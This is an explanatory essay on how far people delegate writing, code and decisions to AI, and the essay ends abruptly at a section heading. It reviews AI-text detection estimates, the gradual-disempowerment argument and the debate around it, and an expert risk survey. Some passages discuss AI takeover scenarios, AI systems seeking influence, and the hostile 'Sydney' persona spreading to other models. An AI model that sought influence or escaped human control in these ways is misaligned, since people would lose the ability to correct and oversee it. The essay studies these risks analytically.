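# Have people handed too much to AI? The case for and against delegating writing, storytelling and decisions

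## What delegation to AI means and how far it has gone

To delegate is to give a task or a choice to another party to handle on one's behalf, as a client does with a solicitor or a minister with a civil servant. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have also delegated a growing amount of writing to large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. According to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, around half of US adults use chatbots and 24% of adults use them daily. Some people and institutions now hand over stories, computer code and decisions as well. People disagree about whether this delegation has gone too far, and their dispute is hard to follow because they use "autonomy", "agency" and "control" to mean several different things.

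### The terms

A tenant whose boiler has failed can delegate more or less of the work of complaining to her landlord. She might write the letter herself and correct two words that a spell-checker underlines. She has then handed over one small task and sees every change. She might instead paste rough notes into a chatbot, read the polished page it returns, strike out a sentence and send it. The complaint is still hers, but the chatbot wrote most of it. Or she might use an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human input. She types "get my boiler fixed", and the agent looks up the tenancy agreement, writes and sends a letter to the landlord, and accepts an appointment for Thursday. She has now delegated choices too, including what to ask for and which offer to take.

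System autonomy is how much an AI system does without a person specifying or approving each step. A chatbot has more of it than a spell-checker, and an agent has more than a chatbot. The term does not imply that the system has a mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some operational autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. They propose this term to avoid crediting the system with human-like intentions.

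Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to form her own judgements and act on them. It can vary independently of system autonomy. If the tenant has read up on her rights and decided what she will settle for, an agent that haggles with the landlord all week does not reduce her capacity to judge. A chatbot that only answers questions has very little system autonomy. Yet if she asks it whether she has a claim, gets a wrong "no" and drops the matter without questioning the answer, she has let the chatbot replace some of her own judgement.

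Human agency means people's practical ability to shape outcomes, alone or through institutions. Delegating to AI may well increase it. For example, a tenant who writes little English can now use AI to write a letter that her landlord will take seriously.

Control is the hardest of these words to define. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that most writing on the subject concerns losing control of the AI system, while people ultimately care about losing control of outcomes, such as a reliable supply of food. They also argue that control exists at several levels, and that different people can hold or lose it in the same situation. The tenant who has stopped reading her agent's letters has lost control of the wording, but she still controls whether her flat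 is warm as long as she can change the instruction and the new one works.

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people monitor, correct, stop or overrule an automated system. One form is a human in the loop, as when the agent shows the tenant every letter and waits for her approval. She also has oversight, without being in the loop, if the agent sends a daily log and offers a stop button. Neither arrangement guarantees that she pays attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the tenant might approve a letter that gives the wrong date for the breakdown even though the plumber's dated note is on the table.

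### Four claims inside "too much"

The complaint that people have handed too much to AI contains at least four claims, and each calls for different evidence.

One concern about delegating to AI is deskilling, which means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Deskilling differs from cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a notebook or a chatbot, to do part of one's thinking. Offloading can be harmless, as with a shopping list. To test for deskilling, a researcher has to take the tool away and compare its users' work, such as a letter, with that of people who never had it.

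Another concern is that culture narrows. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what many people produce, even where each piece is as good or better. A reader would have to compare a thousand tenants' letters written with the chatbot to a thousand written without it to detect this, because one tenant's letter can't show it.

Another claim is that people stop judging for themselves. Experimenters can test this by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

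The claim that control cannot be taken back is about reversibility, meaning whether people can in practice recover a task or power they have delegated, and how hard that would be. The tenant can cancel her agent this afternoon. But if the letting company has dismissed the staff who read letters and its own agent now handles all repairs, writing her own letters will not bring those staff back. For whole societies, this worry is called gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover.

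Delegation to AI may have gone too far in one respect but not in another. People could forget how to write a formal letter and still be able to judge whether one is good. A country's writing could become more uniform while its citizens remained able to switch the AI systems off. Evidence of one problem is therefore not evidence of another unless someone shows a link between them.

### How researchers detect AI-written text

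Nobody keeps a register of how texts are written, so most estimates of the extent of delegation rely on examining the texts themselves. Supervised classifiers learn from texts already known to be human-written or AI-generated; the most used in recent studies is the commercial detector Pangram. Perplexity methods such as Binoculars measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Other researchers track how often certain words occur in a whole body of writing, without classifying individual texts.

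All detectors err in two directions. They flag some human texts (false positives) and miss some machine texts. If *s* is the share of AI texts that a detector catches, *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags and *θ* the true share of AI texts, then the flagged share is *q* = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)*f*, and so

*θ* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

An openly available version of Pangram, an AI-text detector, catches about 72% of fully AI-generated English text on one standard benchmark and flags 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022. At those rates, if it flagged 25% of a set of texts, about 30% would actually be AI-generated. If it flagged 5%, less than 1% would be.

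The best detectors are now very good at clear cases. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. General-purpose models were given a plain prompt asking who had written each one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 both caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini flagged one as AI-generated and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs. Detection is harder on the open web. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that Pangram does best on texts of more than 100 words, in complete sentences, from domains well represented online, and the open version flags 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language.

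Texts that mix human and AI writing are harder to classify than those written entirely by one or the other, because researchers disagree on what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues classed text as AI prose even after the lightest machine edits in one benchmark they used, which changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram sets a higher threshold. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses three categories instead of a single cutoff, sorting books into those with no flagged passages, those with up to 25% and those with more.

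Desai and colleagues also distinguish who came up with a text's ideas from who wrote its prose, which gives four combinations. The tenant's redrafted letter has human ideas and AI prose. If she had asked the chatbot what to complain about and then written the letter in her own words, it would have AI ideas and human prose, and a detector of AI prose would classify it as human. Three leading models correctly identified the origin of ideas in 89–90% of cases, against 87% for IdeaLens, the one specialised tool. The prevalence figures for the web count only AI prose, so they leave out people who get their ideas from AI and write the text themselves.

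An AI detector can work well across a million pages and still be too unreliable to judge a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the prize had not reached a conclusion when researchers described the case later that autumn.

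### The web

The most careful estimate for the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They drew 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, between January 2019 and August 2026. They used two AI-text detectors, running the open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on the pages with English text, and measured how often each raises a false alarm using the 30 snapshots from before 2022. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

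The stated interval, 22.9 to 24.4%, looks too narrow. Nobody has labelled AI pages from the real web, so the share of AI texts that the detectors catch comes from benchmarks, where many of the texts were written by 2023-era models. Separating a change in that share from a change in actual AI use also depends on an assumption in the statistical model. Binoculars did hardly better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends on one other detector. For non-English pages, that detector caught only 36% of the AI texts in the benchmark, so the correction for missed texts is very large.

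Pew Research Center ran the same open detector over the same archive and flagged 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. Pew did not correct for missed texts, but that explains little of the gap, because with a catch rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula raises Pew's 10% to only about 13%. The rest probably comes from the teams' different cut-offs. Pew chose one that matched the labels of Pangram's more accurate commercial product, and it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' cut-off flagged 4.5% of comparable pages. They also dropped very short pages, and longer pages contain AI text more often. Both studies show a steep rise, but until someone reconciles them, any estimate from a tenth to a third is defensible for English pages in mid-2026.

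Much of the web predates ChatGPT, so the share of AI writing among all pages differs from the share among new ones. Pew found signs of AI authorship in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles and lists. It sampled 55,400 English-language addresses from Common Crawl and ran the pages through three detectors, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that 36% of new articles were primarily AI-generated one year after ChatGPT's launch, 48% after two years, and roughly 50% since then. The AI share of all pages can still rise while the share of new articles stays level, because new pages keep being added. The level share is harder to reconcile with the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues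 found, unless other kinds of pages account for it.

So far, small businesses have delegated far more of their public web writing to AI than governments and universities have. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% in the least central. The two lowest groups, which include many hair salons, roofing contractors and dog-walkers, accounted for 79% of the net increase since 2021. The share was about 6% on .gov and .edu addresses, against 29.5% on .com. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles in American newspapers from summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets.

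None of these numbers distinguishes a roofer who had AI tidy up his own text from one who typed a six-word prompt and published the result. The corrected web estimate deliberately counts both generated and edited text, so it is an upper limit on how much writing people have delegated entirely to AI. It doesn't measure how many decisions they delegated along with the writing.

### Scientific papers and press releases

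Scientists have taken up AI writing faster than almost anyone. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examines 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and estimates that 89% of those from December 2025 show signs of language model use.

The researchers estimated the minimum share of AI-edited abstracts by tracking 379 style words that language models favour. For each word, they extended the 2018–2022 trend to predict *p*, the share of abstracts that would contain it without AI, and compared this with *q*, the share that did. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the old trend predicted 33%. Even if every AI-edited abstract contained "these", the share of abstracts edited with AI must be at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. Sets of many words give higher minimums, and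 the researchers used the highest one that was statistically stable. In simulations where the true share was known, this estimate came within two percentage points of it.

Estimates depend heavily on the method. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were written with help from language models. The newer method gives 31% for the same year, on a somewhat different set of papers. Its weak point is the assumption that human vocabulary would have stayed on trend, since people may have picked up language models' style or learned to avoid it. Surveys lend the higher estimates some support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing.

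The 89% figure measures assistance, and one AI-polished paragraph is enough for a paper to count. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared extracts of equal length, they found traces of AI in 68% of extracts from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries, as one would expect if many authors use AI to fix their English, much as the tenant uses it on her rough notes.

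Some authors have delegated the checking too. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in papers from 2025 across four large collections. The estimate is based on comparing the number of references that match no existing publication with the earlier background rate, and on the assumption that the trend up to August held until December. The invented citations are spread over many papers, with a few in each, which suggests that they come more from ordinary authors who did not check than from a handful who faked references wholesale.

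*Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) looks for signs of delegation without an AI detector, by counting submissions to arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before publication. Outside computer science, submissions kept growing at their usual 8% a year through the first three years of ChatGPT. Growth jumped around the turn of 2026, shortly after companies released models that can work unsupervised for long stretches. Mathematics papers without a computer-science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and single-author mathematics papers rose by 70% within a year. In September 2026 arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions, and from October it limited each submitter to two a month. The timing fits a switch from getting help with prose to delegating whole pieces of research, but most of the evidence is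 timing. Mathematics grew most, yet in the one available survey mathematicians were the least likely to have adopted a popular coding agent. Contaldi suggests that AI agents speed up fields that consist of formal reasoning and writing more than fields that need experiments. An AI agent gathered the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft of his own paper under his direction.

The newest available figure for press releases is old. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) found that AI-modified text levelled off at around 15% on PRWeb and PRNewswire, though its method also falsely flagged 2–3% of text from before ChatGPT. The share is probably higher now, since AI text has become more common on the web.

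### Code, research and reading

The figures for computer code come from the companies themselves. Google put the share of its code written by AI at 75% in April 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its own systems in May. No outsider has checked either number, and both companies sell the tools in question. The figures also measure only who wrote the lines. An engineer who specifies a function and reads the result before approving it has delegated the typing and much of the design, but still decides whether to use the code. The figures don't distinguish this from approving code without reading it, which leaves the engineer making that decision in name only.

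Anthropic also rates pieces of its AI research by how large a part Claude plays in them. In August 2026, it classed 26% of that work as work that Claude "leads", still under human supervision. This comes closer to counting delegated decisions than any measure of how much text or code AI writes. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the measurement depends partly on the system being studied.

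The choice that the general public most often delegates to AI may be a small one, made while searching the web. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries at the top* found in a February 2026 survey that 60% of US adults ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Someone who reads only the summary lets AI decide which sources matter and what they say overall, often without having asked it to. The survey did not record how many people also open the links.

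## The case that society is losing influence by degrees

Some researchers argue that many small handovers to AI could add up to a loss that nobody can reverse, even if each one, such as reading an AI summary instead of the pages behind it, gives up very little and is easy to undo. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the fullest version of this argument, and later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It describes how people could lose influence even if each AI system did roughly what its owner asked, without the misuse or sudden seizure of power that most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve.

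### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for the degree to which a system gives people what they want. They apply it to AI systems and also to large social systems such as a national economy. Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned: people's deliberate efforts to steer them, and their dependence on human work and thought.
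3. If AI takes over much of that work and thought, both of these weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

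The claims about how societies work today rest on history and economics. The other claims are forecasts, which the researchers support with reasoning and analogies rather than new data.

Schools illustrate the two kinds of alignment. Voters who want better schools can elect a party that promises them. This is explicit alignment, which also works through consumer choices, strikes and boycotts. But a government also needs engineers, nurses and taxpayers, so it has a reason to run schools even if nobody can vote it out. This is implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it matters more than the explicit kind, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. A government with AI engineers and tax revenue from AI companies might still face elections, but it would no longer need schools to supply its workers and taxpayers.

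### The economy and the state

About 70% of US economic output goes to consumer spending, and about 60% pays for labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and, as customers, decide what most of it is for. A café serves decent coffee because its customers have money, which they mostly earn by working. If AI did the work, those customers would lose their wages. Workers would also lose leverage, because employers could use AI to replace strikers and to staff industries that many people refuse to work for.

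When earlier machines destroyed jobs, people moved to new ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could compete for those new jobs too, because it could do nearly all mental work, while earlier machines automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic. Most of their economic case depends on this premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to follow much the same path as electricity.

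The researchers distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, through shares or state payments, while controlling an ever smaller part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. People might see little warning of either in their wages. In a simplified model the researchers present, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

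States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials to apply the law, and this dependence gives people some power. Governments funded mainly by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, tend to answer less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to rely on AI profits. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup. Automated forces would remove both checks. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

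The oil comparison supports only the claim that states tend to become less accountable to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway is an exception, since it was already a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one. But its government still needs Norwegians for almost everything else, and a heavily automated state would not.

### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the theory of cultural evolution to discuss culture, which includes beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. In this theory, ideas and practices spread somewhat like genes, because people copy some more often than others. People copy a bread recipe because it feeds them and a chain letter because it frightens them. Both have so far needed people to remember them and pass them on.

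This need for hosts has limited how harmful a culture can become. Useful ideas tend to spread because the communities that hold them do well, while very destructive ideas tend to disappear because their communities fail. A sect that forbids its members to have children must keep finding converts or die out. The limit is loose, and murderous ideologies have survived for years, but they all needed enough living believers to carry them on.

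Earlier technologies left this dependence in place. The printing press copied books, but people still wrote, chose and read them. An AI system can write stories, choose which to recommend and summarise them for another AI system. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as the first technology that could replace human thought in every role it plays in culture. If it did, ideas could spread because they are easy for AI systems to process and pass on, whether or not they benefit people.

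Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and companies trained later models on data that included this text. In informal tests, models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, fell into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The case shows a cultural pattern passing from one AI system to others through published text, though the harm was small. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating, so it isn't yet an example of culture that doesn't need human hosts.

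AI could also make culture more harmful even if people remain its only audience. Websites already test headlines to see which attract the most clicks. AI could do the same with whole stories, conspiracy theories or political creeds, and find the ones that best exploit people's weaknesses. It could do so faster than people learn to resist. Society took years to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and it may have less time to adjust to the next such problem. This argument is easier to accept than the one about AI systems spreading ideas among themselves, because it only requires a faster form of something companies already do.

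People would have good reasons to go along with this. Patience, affection and individual teaching are in short supply, and AI can offer some version of each at any hour. Avoiding AI systems also becomes harder as more of social life passes through them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the way people already need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

The milder outcome they foresee might look like success. Human writing and art could flourish but have little effect on what most people see and believe. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal within the surrounding states. In the more extreme outcome, AI systems sustain ideologies that are bad for people, since these no longer need human believers to survive.

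Unlike the economic argument, the cultural one faces the difficulty that culture shapes what people want, so it is hard to tell when a culture has stopped giving it to them. Suppose AI-written stories taught a generation to prefer AI companions to friends, and these people were content. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the problem but answer that one can still compare how different cultures affect human welfare. That works for hunger or violence, but it helps less with AI companions, because people would disagree about whether such a life is good, and the stories would have influenced their opinions.

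The shift is also hard to measure. The researchers propose tracking how much widely consumed content comes mainly from humans, but the available web figures count what websites publish, whether or not anyone reads it.

### How a loss in one area weakens the others

Using one of the three systems to correct another can create new risks. If AI takes most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it for their living, just when it needed them less. Using the state to protect culture carries a similar risk, since a government with the power to keep harmful AI content from its citizens could also decide what they may read.

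Harm can also spread directly between the economy, culture and the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway lawmakers and public attitudes, and AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits. The links between these areas do not inherently favour human interests, so power gained in one can be used to gain power in another.

But the same links can also spread improvements. Tobacco companies lost much of their influence when medical evidence changed public opinion and governments restricted advertising and smoking. Kulveit and colleagues believe that economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned now, so they need to explain why the links would spread decline more than recovery. They argue that all three face the same pressure to replace people with AI.

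### Competition without a plan

The pressure comes mainly from competition. A company that insists on human approval of every decision may act more slowly than its rivals, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind one that doesn't. AI is also easier to scale up, since training a human expert takes years and copying software takes only computing power. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules when they hire people, while few such rules apply to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, predicts an intermediate stage in which people compete first with human–AI teams.

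A small calculation shows how little ill will this requires. Imagine two haulage companies of equal size. At one of them, a manager signs off every contract and route that an AI system proposes, and the company grows by 5% a year. The other lets its system act alone and grows by 8%. After *t* years, the first company's share of their joint output is

1.05^*t* / (1.05^*t* + 1.08^*t*).

After 25 years, the first company, which requires human sign-off, is 3.4 times its original size, and the second is 6.8 times. The first now accounts for about a third of their joint output, and after 50 years it would account for about a fifth. It has grown the whole time, and nobody at either company wanted people to have less say.

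The result holds only if the gap lasts. One unsupervised mistake that halved the second company during those 25 years would wipe out its lead. A law requiring sign-off at both companies would also remove the advantage, at least until a competitor arrived from a country without such a law. Human approval therefore becomes less common only where it costs companies more than the mistakes it prevents and no rule requires it of every competitor.

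People may also stop investing in human ability before AI can replace it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to read X-rays by the time she qualifies has less reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has less reason to pay for her training. If enough students and hospitals reason this way, there will be too few radiologists, and hospitals will have to rely on AI whether or not it is good enough. This would make a handover harder to reverse, because fewer people would have learned to do the work.

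### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in New Zealand, that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and that people were gradually becoming their servants by building and tending them. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing too late to stop it, so they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted.

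Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied similar concerns to machine learning in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". He expected machine learning to make society much better at achieving whatever it can measure, to the detriment of things it can't, and he called the possible result a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He thought a sudden takeover was unlikely, but he also expected training to produce some systems that try to expand their own influence and might eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

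Kulveit and colleagues add an explanation of why institutions have served people, and their argument doesn't depend on AI systems seeking influence. The explanation also accounts for why Butler's fear has not come true in 160 years. Machines have needed people to build, run and repair them, and this need has given people wages and bargaining power. The long record of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, though it is a reason to ask for proof that machines' need for people is disappearing.

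### Whether AI has to be misaligned

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how a small group could use AI to seize power, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger on the same scale as a takeover. He thinks the convincing versions of it depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining most of the power. He argues that if AI systems were loyal and truthful, people could use them to protect their own position. Jan Kulveit and two of his co-authors, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, have replied to him.

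Kulveit's answer depends on whom the systems are loyal to. He assumes that a ministry's AI will serve the ministry as an institution rather than the minister nominally in charge. He compares the minister to the British king. HM Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money. Kulveit thinks that an AI system loyal to one person, such as a president, would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which other parts of the state would fight.

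Davidson asks why officials would let their own AI systems bypass them, and why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Davidson is right almost by definition if an AI system that serves an institution at the expense of the people in it counts as misaligned. But if that system counts as aligned because it does what its developer and buyer intended, Kulveit is right that solving alignment in the usual sense is not enough.

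Krueger also expects safe AI systems to perform worse than less safe ones, so that companies under competitive pressure choose the less safe ones even when they know how to build safer ones. Davidson accepts this version of the argument, but he would describe it as pressure to hand over to misaligned AI. He thinks this description captures the danger better than a story about economy, culture and state weakening each other.

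### Whether owners would keep control

Davidson also argues that people will own the AI systems and so will keep the money. People could have AI invest for them, much as fund managers do now, and a government could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. He adds that AI systems would probably save very little, since they are easy to copy and competition among them would push their earnings down to the cost of running them.

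Kulveit replies that ownership depends on the state enforcing it, so people who live off investments rely on the state more than people who live off wages. Davidson objects that property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud answers that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In an economy where nobody can earn a wage, everybody is in the pensioner's position.

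Duvenaud also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another participant in the debate replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. If so, the rules enrich a small group of human investors, which supports Davidson's view that the real danger is a concentration of power among people. For someone outside that group, it may not matter much whether power goes to AI systems or to a few people.

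On culture, Davidson expects people with money to pay for ideas and entertainment that are good for them, and to avoid AI systems that spread harmful ones. Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as fixed. He points to people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts for a modest income. He thinks these accounts influence American political debate and even some of its wealthiest participants. Davidson replies that the comparison is imperfect because people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners may not use that control to protect anyone. Duvenaud notes that people already produce clickbait for money, and companies that own AI systems would have the same incentive.

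### Whether kings lost power gradually or by force

One critic objected to the comparison with monarchs, arguing that kings did not lose their power through a subtle process. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was executed. His son James II defied it and lost his throne, the American colonies broke away from George III by war, and the French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to the others. By analogy, the critic argued, AI systems would first take some countries by force and other countries would then give in, which would be a conventional AI takeover.

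The history supports both sides, because force settled the main question of who ruled Britain, and the monarch's remaining powers then shrank slowly and with little violence. Kulveit uses the example to show that someone can keep a title, and have officials act in his name, long after he has stopped making decisions. That point does not depend on how the power was lost. The critic's point matters more to whether people would get a warning. If every large loss of power begins with an open fight, preventing takeovers would prevent most of the danger.

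The same critic thought that ideas had also played a part, and that this was closer to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture. French aristocrats read Voltaire because he was wittier than their flatterers, and some came to agree that they should have less power. But wit was scarce then, and AI may make it plentiful. Even if only 1% of AI-generated content defended human interests, it might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it. This is a good reply to the claim that the side with more AI systems must win the argument. But it assumes that people will come across both kinds of content and choose between them, when AI systems may be selecting what they see.

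### Whether leaders would see it coming

Davidson also objects that presidents and company heads want to keep their power. They would have capable AI advisers to warn them, and a slow process would give them time to respond. He therefore doubts that gradual disempowerment needs much attention before it begins.

Krueger replies that leaders could see the danger and still accept it. A ruler might take a bargain that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years and leaves everything to his AI afterwards. If his rivals take such a bargain, he may need to take one too to survive in the short term. Leaders who would all gain from holding back must also agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obvious fair way to do so. Duvenaud adds that leaders regularly choose bad advisers, so good AI advice might not reach or persuade them.

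These replies show only that foresight can fail. Governments have often acted on shared dangers, though frequently late. The disagreement is about whether late action would still work, which depends on how much influence people could take back by then.

### Dependence and permanent loss

A society can depend on a technology for its survival and still decide how to use it. People in rich countries could hardly live without electricity, yet they can replace its suppliers and change the laws that govern them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes this dependence from permanent disempowerment. It describes a sequence in which people transfer important authority to AI, lose meaningful influence as a result, and then lose every realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not mean the later steps will follow, because people may keep the right to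 decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

Each step therefore needs its own evidence. A hospital that schedules all its operations with AI depends on it, but going back to human scheduling becomes very hard only if the staff who could do it have left, every other hospital uses the same system, and the law assumes the system's use. Figures on how widely people use AI measure only dependence.

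The loss of influence would also be permanent only if AI became good enough to replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed people for important work, those people would keep some bargaining power, though they might be worse off than today.

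Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to preserve human influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue and limit AI systems' right to own assets. People could also have AI systems represent their interests in processes too fast for them to follow, though this would mean delegating even more to AI. The researchers expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. They also say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of influence.

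### How experts rate the risk

Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. This was his personal belief, and other people's estimates differ widely.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give their ratings anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated 24 risks from AI, each judging only those in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more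 than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as a global collapse of democracy.

One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI as well as AI decisions that reduce people's control. It was among the most familiar risks, with 127 experts claiming expertise in it, but it did not rank among the five most severe or the five that experts most often named as a top concern. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures against it.

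These percentages are probably too high as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The low ranking of lost agency is not strong evidence against gradual disempowerment, because five years is a short time for a process that might take decades. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine catastrophic harm from an attack than from gradual social change.

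The survey also splits what Kulveit and colleagues treat as one process into several risks. Experts gave concentration of power an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody takes further measures, and competition between AI developers or states a 17% chance. Both ranked among the five most severe risks. So the experts were more worried about the forces that might drive gradual disempowerment than about the loss of agency itself. None of the survey's 24 categories covered whether people could later regain lost influence.

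## The case for keeping writing, storytelling and judgement human

The argument about gradual loss of influence concerns whole societies, and it weakens if AI stops improving. Other writers argue that people should keep certain work for themselves however well machines do it, for reasons that apply even to one person using a chatbot.

Arguments for keeping work human tend not to last if they rely on AI's failings. In *To work for us, AI must not think for us* (April 2026), the economist Dani Rodrik still regarded choosing and framing research questions as his own job and the main source of his advantage. By November he no longer took comfort in this. In "The Five Stages of AI Grief", an essay in Social Europe, he describes asking a chatbot how the White House should respond to an imagined shortage of home care workers in 2027. It produced a memo with cost estimates and, when he asked for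 less conventional ideas, proposed a National Care Corps that would draft young people to care for the old. It also turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh. These are one economist's impressions, not a test of quality, but anyone who shares them needs a reason for keeping such work human that doesn't depend on AI doing it badly.

### Writing as a way of thinking

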